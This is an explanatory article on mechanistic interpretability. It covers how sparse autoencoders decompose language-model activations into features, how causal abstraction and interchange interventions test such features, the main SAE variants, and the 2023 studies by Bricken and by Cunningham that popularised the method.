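# Sparse autoencoder features and causal abstraction: do learned dictionaries yield modular parts of a neural network?

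## Neurons, features and interventions: the background

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of features. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully describes a complicated system. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs. They both address the problem that a network's obvious parts, its neurons, mostly don't correspond to anything a person would use to explain its behavior.

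### Activation vectors, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from earlier ones. A language model works on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one list for each position in the text. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation vector. A vector with 512 entries corresponds to an arrow in a 512-dimensional space, which is why much of the field's vocabulary is geometric.

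Most current language models are transformers. They alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) emphasized in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these layers add to the vector at a position rather than replace it. The running total, which is the token's initial vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, is called the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but even that is few compared with the number of neurons that add to it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber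 the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1.

A neuron is one entry of an activation vector at a place where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Applying the function this way makes the coordinate axes special. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such axes a privileged basis and mostly reserve the word "neuron" for them. The residual stream has no such operation. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that connect to it, and get a model that behaves identically, so in theory its individual coordinates have no special meaning. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that these coordinates do stand out in trained transformers, and tentatively attributed this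 to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time.

### Why single neurons are poor units

Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron responded to one concept, meaning a property people can name, such as "past tense" or "a dog's snout". Some neurons in vision models come close. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher who sees the second neuron fire learns little about the text, and switching it off may disturb how the model processes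 all four kinds of text.

Neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them to give each concept its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with two concepts and two neurons, where the representation is rotated by 45 degrees so that each concept lies on a diagonal between the axes. Both neurons now respond to both concepts, although no information is lost. If the first concept is present with strength 1 and the second is absent, each neuron has the value 0.71. Setting one neuron to zero cuts the reading for the first concept to 0.5 and moves the reading for the second from 0 to −0.5. An edit along the first diagonal would have removed the first concept and left the second unchanged, so the network's separable parts in this case are the two diagonals rather than the individual neurons.

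Training can also favor polysemantic neurons directly. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires in two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. This argument, along with failed attempts to train models with more interpretable neurons, persuaded them that forcing a language model to use few neurons at a time would not make its neurons interpretable.

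### Concepts as directions

The 45-degree example assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. The general form of this assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. If concept 1 has direction w₁, concept 2 has direction w₂ and so on, then a text in which the concepts are present with strengths x₁, x₂, … produces the activation vector x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …. The strengths may depend on the text in complicated ways, but the activation vector is a linear function of the strengths. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

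It is still unclear how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, that networks represent everything they use as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some things that way. Counterexamples to the strong version include some language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and some that place the numbers they add along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate many concepts well. The weak version is hard to refute, because success with one concept in one model implies nothing about other concepts or models. Results also depend heavily on the choice of concept. In a model trained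 on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues complain that many papers assume the hypothesis to justify tools such as sparse autoencoders.

Superposition is the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. If a network uses these, its concepts interfere, so that when one is present, others appear to be slightly present too. This interference does little harm as long as concepts are sparse, meaning that any given text involves only a few of them, and a nonlinear step such as the ReLU can filter out small disturbances. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition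 in toy models trained to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, a network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Shi and colleagues work out a case with three concepts in two dimensions. Each concept has a direction of length 1, and the directions are 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −½. A concept's reading is the ReLU of the inner product between the activation vector and the concept's direction. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the inner products are 1, −½ and −½, the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the readings are exact. If the first two are both present with strength 1, each reads as ½. If all three are equally present, the directions cancel to the zero vector, and no method can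 distinguish this state from one in which all three are absent.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k of m concepts are present at once, a layer with a width on the order of k² log m can hold all m, and a linear readout can recover each to within a small error. For a fixed k, the number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the width. A nonlinear decoder needs a width of only about k log(m/k). Their analysis also shows that, for linear readout, the direction that *represents* one concept has to be nearly perpendicular to the direction that *reads* another. Contrary to a common assumption, the representing directions themselves can be closely similar, provided that the reading directions compensate.

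### Interventions

The claim that a network uses a concept is a causal claim. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism that determines its value from the others. An intervention overrides a mechanism by holding its variable at a chosen value and letting everything that depends on it change accordingly. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its neurons and whose mechanisms are given by its weights. Researchers can measure and set every neuron exactly, which nobody can do with the variables of the weather or an economy, so all the low-level causal facts are available. Researchers still lack a high-level model with a few variables they understand, and a way to test whether the network behaves as that model predicts.

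Two common interventions are ablation and steering. Ablation means setting a neuron or feature to zero, or to its average value, and checking what changes. If ablating a feature destroys a behavior, the feature was necessary for that behavior on the inputs tested. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, such as a feature's, to the activation vector. If this produces the behavior, the direction is sufficient for it in that context. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that both interventions can push a network into states that no real input produces, and its response in those states may reveal little about how it normally works.

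An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, takes the new value from the network itself. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and records the value of some internal part, then runs it on a different input, the base, while holding that part at the recorded value. The part is now in a state that it reaches in ordinary use, although the combination of that state with the rest of the base run may still be unusual.

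### The running sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. The network might add the first two numbers, then add the third to that running sum. The high-level model has one variable for the running sum and another that carries the third number along. The hypothesis is that some part of the network, such as a group of neurons, plays the role of the running sum.

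The network outputs 6 when run on 1, 2, 3. We then run it on 4, 5, 6 and record the state of the chosen location, which by hypothesis encodes 4 + 5 = 9. Finally, we run it on 1, 2, 3 again with the location held in the recorded state. In the high-level model, fixing the running sum at 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12. An output of 6 would mean the swap made no difference. An output of 15 would suggest that the location carries the total of all three source numbers rather than the sum of the first two.

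One success could be luck, and the hypothesis requires a match for every choice of base and source. With the digits 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs. The location for the third number must be tested separately. Holding it at the value it takes on 4, 5, 6 while the network runs on 1, 2, 3 should change the output from 6 to 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. In larger experiments, researchers usually report the share of interventions in which the network and the high-level model give the same output.

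Checking only a network's answers cannot replace this procedure, since a network that added the last two numbers first, or all three in one step, would also answer 6. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses interchange interventions to measure how well rival causal models fit each layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. One causal model adds all three numbers together, and each of the others adds a different pair first.

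### Why correlation is not enough

A less demanding method is to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a concept from activation vectors. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that adds three numbers and has three hidden units. The first unit adds the first two numbers, the second adds all three, and the third copies the third number. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the output.

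| Run | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| 1, 2, 3 with the first unit held at 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The first unit matches the running sum on every input, so any probe would find the sum there. The interchange intervention shows that the network does not use this unit as the running sum, because the output stays at 6, whereas the running-sum hypothesis predicts 12.

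Features are open to the same mistake. A feature that is active on every mention of Korea and on nothing else correlates perfectly with a concept, but later layers might not use it. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims on six levels. The lowest requires only that the activations encode a concept. The fifth requires that intervening on the feature changes behavior through the claimed pathway, and the sixth requires that the explanation predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom of this scale. The concept may also be present when a probe fails, because two rare concepts can share a single dimension so that a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly while the best linear probe explains only half the variance of each.

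### Parts that can change one at a time

A feature can affect the output without being a separate part of the network. The neuron in the 45-degree example strongly affects later computation, but changing it alters two concepts. Informally, a set of parts is modular if an experimenter can set any one of them without changing the others. The diagonals in that example are modular in this sense. Geiger and colleagues, who later defined the idea exactly, describe modular features as having separate mechanisms. They think experiments should determine whether such features are neurons, directions or something more exotic.

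Superposition makes modularity harder to achieve. With three directions in a plane, adding the first concept to a state that contains the second lowers the reading of the second from 1 to ½. In a wide layer with few concepts present, these side effects may be negligible, or they may add up. Sparse autoencoders are designed to learn more directions than the layer has dimensions because their inventors expected superposition, yet people ablate and steer the resulting features as if each could be changed independently. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". Interventions offer a way to test this by checking whether changing one sparse autoencoder feature leaves the others unchanged, and whether the network responds as if only one thing had changed.

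## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, to look for meaningful directions in a network's activations without listing concepts in advance. They collect a large sample of activation vectors from one place in the network and train the SAE to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from one large dictionary. They hope these directions are the ones the network itself uses.

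Sparse autoencoders address a problem called sparse dictionary learning, which comes from neuroscience and signal processing. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field decomposed natural images into sums of a few learned patterns. The results matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) treat the search for a network's features as equivalent to the problem Olshausen and Field described in 1997. Given data vectors x, the problem is to find a matrix D, whose columns are the dictionary directions, and for each x a code f with few non-zero entries, such that x ≈ Df.

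The dictionary has more directions than x has entries, so many codes can rebuild the same x, and the sparsity requirement has to select one. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Classical methods run a separate search for each data point, whereas an SAE computes the code in a single step. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before choosing SAEs, because SAEs can handle billions of data points and because a more powerful method might recover information that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at extracting features from superposition.

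### Training, step by step

To collect training data for their SAE, Bricken and colleagues ran a one-layer transformer on 40 million passages of text and recorded the activations of its 512 MLP neurons. They sampled 250 positions from each passage and shuffled the resulting 10 billion activation vectors so that every training batch mixed many different texts. They then trained the SAE for a million steps on batches of 8,192 vectors, without reusing any.

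The encoder turns each activation vector x into a code f:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

Here x has n entries and f has m entries, one per feature, with m usually several times larger than n. E is an m × n matrix, b is a list of m biases, and c is a vector of n numbers that centers the data. For each feature, the encoder computes a score by taking the inner product of the centered activation vector with one row of E and adding a bias. It then applies the ReLU to the score.

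The decoder turns the code back into an activation vector:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the value of feature i, and dᵢ is that feature's direction. The directions d₁ to dₘ are the columns of the decoder matrix and together form the dictionary. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

The loss combines two goals:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

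The first term of the loss is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is λ, a number the researcher chooses, times the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature values. A larger λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. The L1 penalty is a substitute for the ideal penalty, L0, which counts the active features. A tiny change to a weight almost never changes that count, so L0's derivative is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training, whereas L1's derivative can.

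In the last step, an optimizer such as Adam moves each entry of the encoder, the decoder and the biases slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over the batch. The process then repeats with the next batch. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. Because the loss doesn't include the language model's predictions, Bricken and colleagues could use a feature's effect on the model's output as a separate check on whether the model uses that feature.

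Unless a further rule prevents it, training can reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking feature values and lengthening their decoder directions to compensate, which makes the code no sparser. For example, if a feature's value falls from 2 to 0.2 while its direction grows from length 1 to length 10, the reconstruction is identical but the feature's penalty is ten times smaller. The usual remedy is to hold every decoder direction at length 1. Alternatively, one can multiply each feature's value by the length of its direction when computing the L1 term, so that this rescaling doesn't reduce the penalty.

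### A toy dictionary

A dictionary of three directions in the plane illustrates encoding and decoding. The directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and the diagonal between them, d₃ = (0.71, 0.71). All biases are zero. The encoder computes the inner product of the activation vector with each direction, keeps the largest and sets the other two to zero.

| Activation vector | Scores for d₁, d₂, d₃ | Code | Reconstruction | Error |
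|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2, 0, 1.41 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (2, 2) | 2, 2, 2.83 | (0, 0, 2.83) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, 2.12 | (0, 0, 2.12) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |

The first two vectors lie exactly along dictionary directions, so one feature is enough to reconstruct each of them. The third lies between d₁ and d₃. Its best single match is d₃, so the reconstruction loses the difference between the vector's two coordinates. The code for (2, 2) doesn't use d₁ or d₂, although the vector is also the sum of 2d₁ and 2d₂. An SAE represents a vector with as few features as its dictionary allows. This matters when someone edits a feature, because the edited vector may receive an entirely different code.

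If two features could be active, two codes would reconstruct (2, 1) exactly: (2, 1, 0), which uses d₁ and d₂, and (1, 0, 1.41), which uses d₁ and d₃. The number of active features doesn't distinguish them, but the L1 penalty is lower for the second, whose entries add up to 2.41 rather than 3. The code therefore depends on the training rule as well as the activation vector, and the geometry doesn't make either description the true one.

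The simple encoder would not find either code. If it kept its two highest scores, 2.12 and 2, the reconstruction would be (3.5, 1.5), which is further off than before. Since d₁ and d₃ overlap, their scores count part of the vector twice. A trained encoder can reduce this problem if its rows are free to differ from the dictionary directions. Cunningham and colleagues made the two identical, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the direction that defines it. They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream, but some on MLP activations. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ, and found that features with similar dictionary directions had encoder rows that tilted away from each other, which kept the features from activating each other. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only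 0.5 between a feature's encoder row and its dictionary direction, where 1 would mean they point the same way. This fits Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's result that the directions for reading concepts can compensate for overlap among the directions that represent them.

### Shrinkage and dead features

The L1 penalty increases with a feature's value, rather than depending only on whether the feature is active, so it makes the values too small. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) illustrates this shrinkage with a one-feature SAE that has to reconstruct the number 1. With λ = 1, the loss for a feature value f is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = ½, even though f = 1 would give a perfect reconstruction. For a general λ and a true value a, the loss is lowest at a − λ/2, as long as that is positive. Scaling the values back up after training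 doesn't fully solve the problem, since the penalty may also have led the SAE to learn worse directions.

Another difficulty is that some features stop activating on any input during training. These dead features waste part of the dictionary, because they contribute nothing to the reconstruction and receive almost no signal that could improve them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) counts a feature as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in the paper's SAEs died. The paper also mentions an Anthropic SAE with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive.

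Bricken and colleagues resampled dead features at four points in training. Each time, they identified every feature that had been inactive for the previous 12,500 steps. They replaced each feature's direction with that of a randomly drawn activation vector, favoring vectors that the SAE reconstructed poorly. They also gave the feature a short encoder row and a bias of zero so that it would respond weakly at first and not disturb the others. This worked better than restarting dead features at random, although the loss still jumped after each resampling.

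Gao and colleagues use a less abrupt method. They initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature initially detects its own direction. They also add a loss term that trains the dead features with the highest scores to predict the current reconstruction error. In their largest SAE, with 16 million features trained on OpenAI's GPT-4, only 7% of the features were dead.

### The main variants

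Most later variants change how the encoder determines which features are active. Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in April 2024, address shrinkage by separating the detection of a feature from the estimation of its value. Each feature has a gate score and a magnitude score. If the gate score is positive, the feature's value is its magnitude score after a ReLU, and otherwise it is zero. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate scores, so it no longer shrinks the values used in the reconstruction. An extra loss term trains the gate scores to produce a decent reconstruction themselves, because otherwise training would not push the right gates to open. The two scores share a direction and differ only in scale and bias, so the design adds few weights. In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as standard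 ones for a comparable reconstruction, but each training step took up to 50% more computation.

A TopK SAE, the type that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, has no sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the loss contains only the squared error and the term for dead features. The toy encoder above is a TopK encoder with k = 1. Removing the L1 penalty also removes its shrinking effect on the feature values, and the researcher can set the number of active features directly instead of adjusting λ to reach it. The drawback is that every activation vector gets the same number of features, regardless of how much it contains.

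Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this constraint in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. For a batch of B activation vectors, they keep the Bk highest scores in the whole batch. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two vectors, one with scores 5, 4 and 3 and the other with scores 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The four highest scores are 5, 4, 3 and 1, so the first vector gets three features and the second gets one. In an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, the number of active features ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker that opens a text, where the model has little to represent. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that a vector's code doesn't depend on the other vectors in its batch.

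JumpReLU SAEs give each feature its own threshold θᵢ. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and any other score becomes zero. Suppose a feature's score is about 3 when its concept is present, but can reach 0.4 from interference when the concept is absent. A plain ReLU lets the 0.4 through as a false alarm. Lowering the bias by 0.4 removes the false alarm, but also reduces the genuine value from 3 to 2.6. A threshold of 0.4 also removes it, but leaves the 3 unchanged. Gated SAEs, with their shared directions, are mathematically equivalent to this design but use a different loss.

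Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. They also replaced the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active features. This loss is hard to train with because, for any single input, a small change in a feature's threshold almost always leaves the loss unchanged. Averaged over many inputs, the loss does change smoothly, because raising the threshold slightly switches the feature off for a few of them. The training method estimates this effect from the inputs whose scores fall within a narrow window around the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, the resulting SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at the same sparsity, and at least as well as TopK SAEs. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more features that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such features tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than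 0.06% of a JumpReLU dictionary of about 131,000 features.

Matryoshka SAEs change the loss instead of the activation rule. In a large ordinary dictionary, sparsity favors specific features over general ones. Representing a comma with one "comma" feature is sparser than using two features, one for "punctuation mark" and one for "this particular mark". The general feature may therefore disappear, or it may fail to activate in some cases that more specific features cover instead, a problem known as absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a series of increasing sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m. The SAE reconstructs the activation vector using only the first m₁ features, then only the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is the sum of the squared errors of all these reconstructions. The earliest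 features take part in every reconstruction, including those with few features available, so training favors general features there, while later features can specialize. In their tests, the method reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse.

### Which variants are in use

By November 2026, Barez and colleagues were describing the L1 design mainly as a baseline for comparison. They found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs were the most commonly reported for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, one of the main open collections, in December 2025. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe it as a set of JumpReLU SAEs and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its training also used a version of the Matryoshka loss, which combines easily with the other designs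 because it does not change the activation rule. BatchTopK is also still in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, a July 2026 paper on features that last over several tokens, uses it for every SAE in its experiments.

The choice of variant affects more than reconstruction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven types for *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests that check, among other things, whether single features match known concepts and whether different concepts have different features. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than the others on the standard measures of reconstruction and sparsity but clearly better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with dictionary size. Better scores on the standard measures did not reliably lead to better results on the other tests.

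### Measuring sparsity and error

Nearly every paper on SAEs reports three numbers. The first is the average number of active features per activation vector, usually called L0. According to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier work found the most interpretable features in SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200, whose dictionaries contain thousands or millions of features.

Variance explained measures how much of the variation in the activation vectors the reconstructions capture. One adds up the SAE's squared errors over many vectors, divides by the total from always guessing the average vector, and subtracts the ratio from 1. The three vectors in the toy example average (2, 1). Guessing this each time gives squared errors of 1, 1 and 0, or 2 in total. The toy SAE's squared errors are 0, 0 and 0.5, so it explains 1 − 0.5/2 = 75% of the variance, with an L0 of 1.

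High scores on both measures don't guarantee a useful dictionary. With an unlimited number of features, an SAE could give each possible activation vector its own direction and reconstruct it perfectly with one active feature. Gao and colleagues point out that such an SAE would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". It would just list the vectors without capturing what they have in common.

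An SAE's reconstruction error shrinks as the dictionary grows, but apparently not to zero. For SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the unexplained share of the variance from the number of features and the number k of active ones. The formula fits much better with a term that doesn't vanish as the dictionary grows. At k = 32 that term is about 0.2, so about a fifth of the variance would stay unexplained even with unlimited features. This is an extrapolation from finite dictionaries. The remainder may be noise, or structure that a sparse sum of directions can't capture.

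An error that is small in squared length may still matter to the language model, and a large one may not. The third measure, loss recovered, tests this by replacing the activation vectors with their reconstructions while the model runs, and checking how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. The formula is

loss recovered = (H₀ − H\*) / (H₀ − H)

where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H\* is its loss with the reconstructions in place, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation vectors. Perfect reconstructions score 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

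This percentage can make an SAE look much better than it is, because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage, especially in the residual stream. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 when the layer is set to zero. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.2 recovers 98%, but a rise of 0.2 is a serious decline in a language model's performance. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2%. With its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. Bricken and colleagues also consider their own percentages overestimates. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high figures without an SAE by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer.

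## The two studies of 2023 that made the method popular

Two studies made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) popular. Cunningham and colleagues posted theirs as a preprint on September 15, 2023, and Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, published theirs on October 4. Both teams trained SAEs on small language models, compared the features with neurons or other directions, and intervened on some features to see how the model's predictions changed.

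Both teams had earlier work to build on. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer, though their dictionary had fewer directions than the stream has dimensions. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge later used an SAE to learn a dictionary larger than the layer in a one-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues credit them with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was exploring several approaches. Sharkey is also the last author of the Cunningham paper.

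### Four thousand features from 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues called their one-layer transformer "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on its MLP layer, and analyzed one with 4,096 features in detail. Across 100 million examples, 168 of these features were never active and another 292 were active less than once in a million, which left 3,636 for the main analysis.

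The effects of features are unusually easy to calculate in a one-layer model. After the MLP layer, the model only applies linear maps and a rescaling step to get a score, or logit, for each possible next token. A feature therefore adds to each logit an amount roughly proportional to its own value, and researchers can read from the weights which tokens it promotes. In a deeper model, later layers can combine features in more complicated ways. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this might limit how far their results generalize, but were somewhat reassured by other teams' work on multilayer models.

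Their case studies cover features for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A simple rule can recognize each kind of text. For example, the rule for DNA measures how much more likely a string is as a random sequence of the letters A, T, C and G than as text from the training data as a whole. The researchers compared each rule's output with the feature's activity. They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, trained an SAE on it, and looked for the feature with the most similar activity.

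| Feature | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with the closest feature in the second transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. That share is 25% at the feature's lowest activation values and 98% at values above 5. The feature also misses some Arabic text, such as certain occurrences of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature is active. The authors attribute the low figure for base64 mostly to the rule, which also accepts hexadecimal strings, although these have a feature of their own.

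No single neuron matches the Arabic feature. The neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Across all neurons, the 20 texts that activated each one most strongly included only one Arabic example. The feature's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, so someone inspecting neurons one at a time would almost certainly miss it.

### How interpretable the typical feature was

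The authors say they cherry-picked the case studies because these features were easy to analyze. To assess typical features, one author, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He judged strong and weak activations separately, because many polysemantic neurons seem to represent one concept when judged only by their strongest activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the authors considered any score above 8 quite interpretable.

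A larger automated test gave a similar result. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron from examples, then used the explanation to predict its activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude had to judge whether a feature or neuron makes a given token more likely. It averaged 74% accuracy for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

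High ratings could still reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. To check this, the authors shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the features it found were active on just one token, such as "span" or "file". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the authors could not make sense of them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

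### Which of Anthropic's evidence was causal

The ratings, the correlations with rules and the match between the two transformers come from observation alone. Bricken and colleagues also intervened on the network, replacing the whole MLP layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. This recovered 79% of the loss with 4,096 features and 94.5% with 131,072. The intervention tests the dictionary as a whole, so a different dictionary that produced the same reconstructions would get the same score, even if none of its features made sense individually.

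They tested individual features by ablation. For the Arabic feature, they ran the model on a text up to the MLP layer, subtracted the feature's contribution at every position, and then ran the rest of the model. In an example where the feature had been active throughout, this made the model worse at predicting every Arabic token and better at predicting a period. They ran such ablations for all the features in the dictionary.

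They also steered the model by holding a feature at a high value while it generated text. In one example, they prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue with more numbers, and held the Arabic feature at its highest observed value. Across the features they tried, the generated text matched their interpretation of the feature. Since the SAE's training never involves the model's output, these results are good evidence that the directions play a role in the model's computation.

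Features with similar activity in the two transformers did not always have similar effects on the output. The median correlation in activity between a feature and its closest counterpart in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But the two Arabic features had a correlation of 0.91 in activity and only 0.23 in their effects on the logits. Another pair, active on an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE*, had a correlation of 0.98 in activity and a negative one in logit effects. Both features strongly promoted the period that comes next in citations, but their effects on almost all other tokens differed. *Towards Monosemanticity* attributes the difference to interference from superposition, which does little harm when it affects tokens that were already very unlikely. When the effects were weighted by the tokens that actually came next, features with similar activity did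 have similar effects.

Bricken and colleagues describe their best-studied features as "functionally specific causal units". The experiments support this insofar as changing the feature has an appropriate effect on the output, but they do not establish that each feature can change without disturbing the others. The team subtracted one feature's contribution, which leaves the others unchanged by construction, and did not report whether the SAE would still assign the edited vector the same values for its other features.

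The authors acknowledged that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgment. Their interpretations also fitted low activations less well than high ones, which might mean that some features lie at a slight angle to the correct directions. They suspected that the L1 penalty might favor overly specific features, such as separate ones for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. But they thought the model itself probably used some such features, because they allow sharper predictions than adding up the effects of "the" and "physics".

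### Cunningham and colleagues: features in the residual stream

Researchers cite the other founding paper as either "Cunningham et al. 2023" or "Huben et al. 2024", but both citations refer to the same study and are not independent evidence. The first is the preprint, whose author list begins with Hoagy Cunningham and Aidan Ewart. The second is the ICLR 2024 conference version, which has the same title and the same five authors but lists Robert Huben first. Logan Riggs appears as Logan Smith in the conference listing.

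Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of two open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. They trained each SAE on between 5 and 50 million activation vectors, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

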